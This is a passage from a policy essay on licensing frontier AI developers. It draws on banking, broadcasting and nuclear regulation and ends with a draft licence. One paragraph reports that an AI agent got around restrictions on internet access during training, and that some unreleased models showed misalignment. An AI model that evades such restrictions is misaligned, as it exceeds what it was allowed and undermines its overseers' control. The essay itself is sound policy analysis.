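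Finally, the result depends on disasters being rare, and many people in the field think they are not. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. If a shortcut had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and the developer knew it, a licence worth 20 would deter the developer from taking it. Fear of losing a licence is therefore most useful when the risk is large and obvious to the firm taking it.

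### Incumbents as a source of risk

Banking regulators had good reason to worry about newcomers, because new American banks failed more than twice as often as small established ones between 2000 and 2014. In AI, by contrast, the incumbents have the strongest and least understood systems.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that safety problems can arise at an established developer before customers can use a model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and that Altman had described "various degrees of misalignment" in its unreleased models, meaning that they did not reliably pursue their developers' intended goals. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation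 of top AI models* (2026). A month later, Campbell (2026) reported the company's response in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside both firms. Many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models, which are far more capable than the public ones. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees spoke anonymously, and neither company has published the tests that worried them.

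A licence that only screened newcomers would leave most of the risk in place if that risk came mainly from the leading developers. Suppose that three leaders each have a 1.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and two followers each have a 0.25 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 per cent, as it was with five equal firms. Excluding both followers lowers it only to 4.4 per cent, whereas keeping them and reducing each leader's risk to 1 per cent lowers it to 3.5 per cent.

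Newcomers may not stay behind the incumbents. A follower that reaches today's frontier in a year or two will have models as dangerous as the ones that worry employees now, perhaps with fewer safety staff and less money for security. It might also release their weights. The public knows more about incumbents' accidents because journalists and former employees follow those companies closely, so the evidence that incumbents are dangerous doesn't show that newcomers would be safer.

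### What a concentrated industry would cost

Customers would probably pay more for AI if fewer firms sold it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the industry is already too concentrated. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Closed models, which customers can use only through their developers, account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper. Customers who have built software around one model find it expensive to switch. When OpenAI changed access to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

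For illustration, if customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and licensing raises prices by 10 per cent, they pay an extra $50 billion over five years. If fewer developers reduced the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points over the same period, as in the example of five firms and three, the reduction would be worth $190 billion, more than customers would pay in higher prices. If the risk fell by less than half a percentage point, the higher prices would cost more than the reduction was worth. Customers would also lose the benefits of products that excluded firms would have built.

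Critics of licensing also expect regulatory capture. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that legislators who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. The Civitas Institute expects a stagnant market whether regulation or mergers keep competitors out. It argues that competition can reward safe developers if customers know enough about the risks. That might work for risks that customers bear themselves, but they have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a foreign government to steal.

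The same distinction limits the argument against licensing chatbots in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024). Zhang argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the false or offensive material chatbots produce. People can deal with a bad answer by comparing it with others and choosing a better one, but they cannot deal with a catastrophe that way.

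Fewer developers would also mean fewer outside checks. The regulator already has few developers to compare and would have even fewer. An engineer who considers resigning over an unsafe practice needs somewhere else to work, and may keep quiet if the only other employer does the same thing.

The largest drawback of licensing may be political, because a licence that left only two or three frontier developers would make their decisions harder to challenge. According to Mills, some people think the strongest models should stay inside the top companies, which would sell outsiders only the products built on them. A few executives would then decide who benefited from the most capable technology in the world, and independent researchers could not examine it. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

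An antitrust lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows how closely cooperation on safety can resemble a cartel. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. Six days before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

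The plaintiffs say that a collective slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own. In Gan's model, however, one developer that slows to the common speed achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, so a speed limit set by law would avoid their main complaint. But if Congress let a small group of licensed firms set the limit, they could use the same meetings to discuss prices.

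### Whether a few firms are easier to watch and secure

Supporters of a smaller industry argue that a government can protect and inspect three companies more thoroughly than fifty. Thirty inspectors would allow ten for each of three developers, but fewer than one for each of fifty. Theft is more likely with more companies, because a thief needs to break into only one. If each company independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing a model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 5.9 per cent with three companies, 9.6 per cent with five and 64 per cent with fifty. A limit on the speed of AI development would also be easier to check at a few large data centres than at many small ones.

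This argument would be convincing if there were fifty companies at the frontier, but the cost of training now limits them to a handful. A government that can afford ten inspectors for each of three developers can afford them for each of five. If licensing left only three companies, thieves might also concentrate on those. The case for limiting the number would be much stronger if training a frontier model became cheap, though the government would then also find it harder to stop unlicensed training.

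## Choosing the terms of a licence

A licence can screen only newcomers, or it can put every leading developer under inspection. The result depends on a few drafting choices, starting with who needs a licence.

### Whom to cover

Most proposals pick out developers by the computing power they use in training. Officials can estimate this before a run starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But computing power is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes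 reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

S. 2938 applies a threshold of 10^26 training operations to each model separately, so it would have missed most of Anthropic's models that year. The blueprint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would do better because it covers a whole company once the company has trained any model at that scale and spent $100 million on training in the past year. But it would still miss a newcomer that reached the frontier using only smaller models.

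A regulator could lower the threshold, but would have to keep lowering it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that training efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year. If a given ability needs a quarter as much computing power each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years. That is below the 10^25 threshold in the ControlAI and Sanders-Casar proposals, and each cut would bring more followers under the licence.

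In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead of the model. They begin with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. o1 improved on earlier models mainly by learning to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

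They also point out that training compute is hard to define. A law would have to specify whether it includes the computing power used to generate training data, spent on a failed run that the developer restarts, or used for learning after a model's release. Developers would have an incentive to choose the definitions that kept them under the threshold. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities.

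Some dangers do not come from any single model. A thief may steal a training method, an employee may sabotage the safety systems, or hundreds of small models may work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's procedures fail. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

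Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. They list possible duties for such a company, ranging from disclosure to the permits and constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but they do not say that it should need a licence.

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. Bank regulators already deal with this by treating firms under common control as one. Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, does the same when one firm holds 25 per cent of another's votes. It also counts spending over 36 months, so a company spending $400 million a year would pass the $1 billion threshold without spending that much in any single year.

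The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Their argument for supervising the whole company is convincing, but it doesn't show that spending should be the only test for coverage. It would be safer to cover a company that meets either a spending test or a computing test, and to review the computing threshold every year.

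Any threshold also affects companies that stay below it. The Dodd-Frank Act put extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion of assets, and the economists Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson reported in 2018 that banks just under the threshold slowed their growth. A regulator should worry if AI companies' spending starts to cluster just below the threshold, or if an unlicensed company releases a model as capable as those of licence holders.

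### Firms already operating

Exempting incumbents is simple, since their customers notice no change and the regulator can spend its first year on a few newcomers. But in AI an exemption would leave the strongest systems unchecked, and in banking a capital rule that exempted existing banks nearly stopped entry in towns of more than 6,000 people.

In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States and allowed each to reopen only with a government licence (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018, *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*). Within ten days, banks with about nine-tenths of the industry's resources had reopened. About 4,000 banks, some of which had already failed that winter, never reopened.

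Officials could work this fast because they had years of examination reports on most banks. Even so, they found it hard to refuse a very large bank. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco doubted that Bank of America was sound, but the Treasury licensed it.

An AI regulator would start without such records and would probably need months to judge each incumbent. Sanders and Casar would halt advanced development in the meantime. A milder rule would give incumbents a provisional licence for a year, during which they could sell their existing models but not start a training run larger than any they had already done. Newcomers could apply on the same day under the same conditions. Incumbents would still have revenue while they waited, an advantage the regulator could partly offset by deciding newcomers' applications first.

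Requiring licence holders to reapply achieves little if none of them can be refused. The large radio stations had to reapply in 1927, and most received better frequencies. If a regulator repeatedly extended provisional licences, or enforced a condition only against newcomers, that would suggest it was afraid to refuse incumbents.

### Published conditions or case-by-case judgement

With published conditions, a newcomer knows what to prepare and a court can check a decision against them. But under free banking, one bad published condition, the bond requirement, caused many of the bank failures. Case-by-case judgement lets officials respond to dangers that the drafters did not foresee, but the FCC's use of its "public interest" standard showed how easily officials can use such power for other ends.

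The law could set exact conditions for security and shutdown, and let the regulator add others only by a published rule or with written reasons. ARI proposes that the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' best practice without being bound by it. The revisions could change the technical requirements but not reduce the margin of safety.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, Khan (2026) warns that a body free to update its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company. Khan recommends the ordinary procedure for American regulations, which requires an agency to invite public comment and explain each change.

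Deadlines protect applicants from delay, but the law must specify what happens when the regulator misses one. According to Khan, OpenAI's framework would require a federal office to evaluate each model before release, but the office could not block it, and the developer could proceed if the office ran out of time. If the office could evaluate ten models a year and received 16, six would be released without a finished evaluation, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model when the office was busiest.

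If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, as under the Sanders-Casar bill, newcomers with little revenue would suffer most from the delay. A better rule would let an applicant ask a court to order a decision within 30 days of the missed deadline, with no approval in the meantime.

If only applicants can appeal, courts will hear challenges to refusals but not to mistaken approvals, which will push the regulator towards approval. Giving outsiders with evidence of danger a right to challenge AI licences could partly correct this, as a similar right did in broadcasting. In 1966 a court ruled that the FCC had to hear a church and local viewers who opposed WLBT's licence, and their challenge eventually led to the station losing it. Rival developers should be able to submit evidence but not to appeal, because they could use appeals to delay a competitor.

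A rise in the number of applicants who withdraw after private talks would be a bad sign, because the regulator may be using the talks to set unpublished conditions.

### What a licence holder stands to lose

Owners can become more careful when their own money is at risk, as the earlier formula showed. A licence can put that money at risk through capital requirements, insurance or personal liability.

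**Capital** can pay for closing a developer safely, but it cannot cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. If serving customers who depend on a developer's models costs $500 million a month, a six-month closure would cost $3 billion. A requirement to hold six months' running costs would grow with the firm, unlike the fixed minimum capital required of nineteenth-century banks.

**Insurance** gives an outsider a reason to inspect the firm, but insurers have no loss records for pricing an AI catastrophe. Each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner pays up to about $160 million into a shared pool, for a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give licensed developers a reason to report one another's carelessness. But they might also use the cost of joining to keep out newcomers, so they should not control admission.

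**Personal liability** has the longest record in banking. From 1863, owners of national banks were liable for an extra amount up to the face value of their shares, a rule known as double liability. If a bank with $50,000 of capital lost $80,000, shareholders with ordinary limited liability would lose $50,000 and depositors $30,000. Under double liability, the shareholders could have to pay that $30,000 as well. Thirty-four states applied the rule to the banks they chartered by 1930.

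Most early research suggested that double liability worked. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that state banks under the rule took fewer risks, although it did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. Anderson and colleagues report that Grossman, like Mitchener and Richardson (2013) in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with stricter liability held more capital and more assets that they could easily sell. The rule may also have encouraged owners to close weak banks before they ran out of money. The blog post *Eugene White on banking* quotes White, an economic historian, as finding that owners often closed national banks voluntarily.

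Comparing states can mislead, because their economies and supervisors differed too. Anderson and colleagues made a closer comparison, between New York and New Jersey in the 1920s. New York applied double liability to its state banks and New Jersey did not, while national banks in both states were subject to it. All the banks in the study belonged to the same Federal Reserve district, and the state banks followed the same federal capital rules as the national ones. Anderson and colleagues compared the gap between state and national banks in New York with the gap in New Jersey. Any difference between the two gaps should reflect the liability rule.

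From 1925 to mid-1929, banks with double liability held no more cash or capital than banks with ordinary liability. During the Depression, banks with ordinary liability lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than banks with double liability, at a time when the typical bank's deposits were shrinking by 2.79 per cent. Anderson and colleagues conclude that double liability reassured depositors, who then watched their banks less closely, and that this may have cancelled out the owners' extra caution.

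That is plausible but not certain, because two states are a small sample and cash and capital are only two signs of risk. A bank whose owners have promised to pay its debts can also hold less capital without putting its depositors at more risk.

The evidence on managers is more consistent. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared New England bankers by whether they married before or after states stopped creditors from taking a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. Banks run by men who married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s.

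The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* proposes bringing back extended liability to shift extreme losses from deposit insurers to bank owners. Extended liability would do much less against an AI catastrophe. In the earlier example, a licence had to be worth 1,994 to deter a shortcut that ends in disaster one time in a thousand. If the licence were worth 20 and the owners were liable for another 20, they would have only 40 at risk.

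Copying the old wording, which tied liability to the face value of shares, would do even less. Nineteenth-century bank shares often had a face value of $100, while many modern companies set theirs at a fraction of a cent. The holders of a billion shares with a face value of $0.0001 would together owe $100,000.

Liability for managers is more useful if it applies before any disaster. American bank regulators can bar individuals from banking. An AI regulator could likewise bar an executive who signed a false safety report or ordered staff to skip a required test, even if no harm followed. The rule would be failing if the regulator punished only junior staff, or if executives stopped putting safety decisions in writing.

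### One licensing body or several

Letting banks choose between state and national charters has at times lowered standards. National banks complained in the 1920s that state banks faced looser rules, and in 1927 the McFadden Act removed many of the limits on national banks' investments.

Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi published the best evidence on rival supervisors in 2014. Federal and state examiners take turns examining state banks on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare how the two graded the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating nearly twice as often as state examiners did. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones, more banks failed. The study found little sign that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs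 in the industry. Concern for the local economy and a lack of resources seemed to matter more.

Banks also gain from changing supervisor. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that banks tended to get better ratings after switching charters, but failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, which included IndyMac and Washington Mutual, both of which failed in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the office and restricted charter changes by banks facing enforcement orders.

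Rival licensing bodies limit the power of any single official, because a refused applicant can apply to another body. That would matter in AI if a president wanted to punish a developer for what its chatbot said. But an appeal to a court offers much of the same protection without letting developers choose the most lenient regulator.

The alternating examinations suggest a compromise. A single body could issue licences while two separate teams examined each developer, and a persistent gap between the teams' findings would show that one had become too lenient. If a market for private examiners develops, ARI envisages a similar arrangement in which each developer would choose one accredited examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the examiners developers chose usually gave better marks than the assigned ones, the regulator would have good reason to stop letting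 developers choose.

### Supervision after entry

Because entry tests predict so little, much of a licence's value depends on later inspections. ARI proposes that a permanent government team examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks, while other officials test the developer's models.

Voluntary inspection has gone further than many critics expected, but the inspected company still controls what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to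 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A licence could make such access compulsory and require the developer to give the regulator the unedited evidence.

A regulator whose only serious penalty is to shut down the business will seldom use it, as the FCC's record shows. Since 1991, banks have instead faced penalties that become more severe as their capital falls. A bank whose capital falls below 8 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 6 per cent, regulators can make it raise money or replace its managers. Once its equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, they must generally close it within 90 days.

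This ladder did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2011 that capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. An AI regulator would have no single number to watch, but it could tie penalties to faults that appear before an accident. A late report might lead to a fine, a failed test of security against theft might lead to a ban on new training runs, and repeated failures might lead to the loss of the licence. If inspectors kept finding faults and the penalties never went beyond fines, developers would soon treat the fines as a cost of business.

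### Closing a bank and closing a developer

The authority that chartered a failing bank closes it, usually on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC to take charge. By then the FDIC has normally invited other banks to bid in secret. Its staff secure the offices and accounts over the weekend, the winning bank takes over the deposits and many of the loans, and the branches open on Monday under a new name. Shareholders usually lose everything, and the deposit insurance fund covers any shortfall. Because customers hardly notice, officials can close a bank without much fear of the consequences.

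Closing a frontier developer would be harder at every stage. The regulator would first have to stop training runs and any AI agents working inside the company. It would also have to protect the trained models and research secrets from theft while thousands of employees looked for other jobs. Hospitals and government departments would need their existing service for months, so some models would have to keep running, with enough staff to monitor them. Any published weights would stay in circulation.

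The obvious buyer for a frontier developer would be another frontier developer. But a sale would leave fewer firms in the industry, and might give a dangerous model to a company that knows no better how to control it. The regulator may sometimes have to lock away or delete the newest model and let a buyer take the customers and older models.

Two rules would make the threat of closure more believable. The licence could treat training and serving customers as separate permissions, so that the regulator could end a company's training without cutting off its users. It could also require the company to prepare a closure plan, as large banks have done since Dodd-Frank, and to practise part of it every year with the regulator watching. The regulator should treat an untested plan, or an executive's claim that the company is too important to stop, as an early warning.

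Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under ARI's blueprint, named senior officials could halt a developer's work or recall a model immediately. The order would lapse unless the government asked a court to extend it within 72 hours and the court ruled within a fixed period. These deadlines would limit the kind of open-ended pressure that ABC faced for almost seven months, though even a three-day halt could harm a developer if officials used it as a threat.

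### Lighter options

A legislator may reasonably decide that nobody yet knows enough to run a licensing scheme. Hadfield's registry would collect the records that a later licensing body would need, and Ball's draft bill would make large developers publish their safety policies. Ball argues there that courts applying ordinary liability law are better suited than licensing to a fast-changing technology, but courts mostly act after harm has occurred.

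Compulsory audits would add outside checks, but Khan notes that those in OpenAI's framework would test whether a developer had followed its own safety policy, and that there are hardly any auditors for such work. As there are about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent. Khan also warns that, depending on who pays, audits could burden a start-up with a fee just as it reached the frontier.

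Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Each developer could choose a body to check that it met a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. This could produce better tests than a single agency would, and it would keep political officials further from individual decisions. But the evidence on bank charters suggests that some developers would choose the most lenient body.

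Protection from liability would also attract the wrong developers. Suppose a company expects $50 million a year in misuse claims and can avoid them by paying $20 million for certification. It gains $30 million. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own use has few customers to misuse it, so it would gain almost nothing from certification, although its model may be more dangerous. Private certification is therefore a reasonable way to improve the safety of products on sale, but a poor substitute for a licence to train.

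### A draft licence

The draft below expires after nine years, as ARI's blueprint does. If start-ups kept reaching the frontier at the past rate, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no new one in that time, so seeing none would be some evidence that the licence was keeping firms out. The draft's figures are starting points for argument.

1. **Coverage.** A company needs a licence if it spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development, or before it starts a training run above a threshold that the regulator reviews every year. Companies under common control count as one.
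2. **Existing companies.** Every covered company must meet the same conditions. Those that apply within 90 days receive a provisional licence for one year, with no extension. Until the regulator decides, they may not start a larger training run than any they have completed.
3. **Conditions.** The regulator must grant a licence to an applicant that passes a theft test and a shutdown drill, sets points at which it will stop training, gives examiners full access, and holds enough money to close safely over six months. The regulator may add conditions only by published rule or, in urgent cases, with written reasons. It may not consider market need or a model's political views.
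4. **Decisions.** The regulator must decide within 120 days and publish its reasons, leaving out only dangerous details and trade secrets. If it is late, a court may order a decision within 30 days. Silence is not approval.
5. **Appeals.** An applicant may appeal against a refusal. Members of the public with evidence of danger may appeal against an approval, but rival developers may not.
6. **Examination.** Two independent teams examine each company in turn. The regulator assigns both and publishes any lasting difference between their ratings.
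7. **Penalties.** The regulator may fine a company, suspend new training, or withdraw its permission to train, in that order unless the danger is urgent. An emergency halt lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator asks a court to extend it.
8. **Closure.** A company that loses its licence must keep essential services running for up to six months under an administrator. It must practise its closure plan every year.
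9. **Executives.** A named executive signs each safety report. The regulator may bar anyone who knowingly signs a false one from the industry.
10. **Records and expiry.** The regulator publishes the date and result of every application, including withdrawals. This law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

A bad version can be shorter and sound just as responsible.

| Clause in the bad draft | What would probably happen |
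|---|---|
| No company may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. | Most models like Anthropic's of 2026 would need no licence. |
| A company that trained such a model before this law took effect already holds a licence. | Nobody would inspect the most powerful developers, and newcomers would pay for tests that incumbents never took. |
| The regulator shall license an applicant if doing so serves the public interest and meets a need in the market. | Incumbents would argue that the market had enough developers, and officials could refuse a company whose chatbot annoyed them. |
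| An application succeeds if the regulator does not refuse it within 60 days. | An understaffed office would let dangerous models through. |
| A company may choose any approved licensing body and may change it at any time. | A company facing a penalty would move to a more lenient body. |
| Every licence holder must carry $1 billion of insurance. | A giant would hardly notice the cost, a start-up might be unable to pay it, and the policy would cover one ten-thousandth of a $10 trillion catastrophe. |
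| The regulator may revoke a licence for unsafe conduct. | With no smaller penalty, the regulator would overlook most faults, but it could still use the threat for political purposes. |
| A council of licence holders shall advise the regulator on safety tests. | The tests would come to match what the incumbents already did. |
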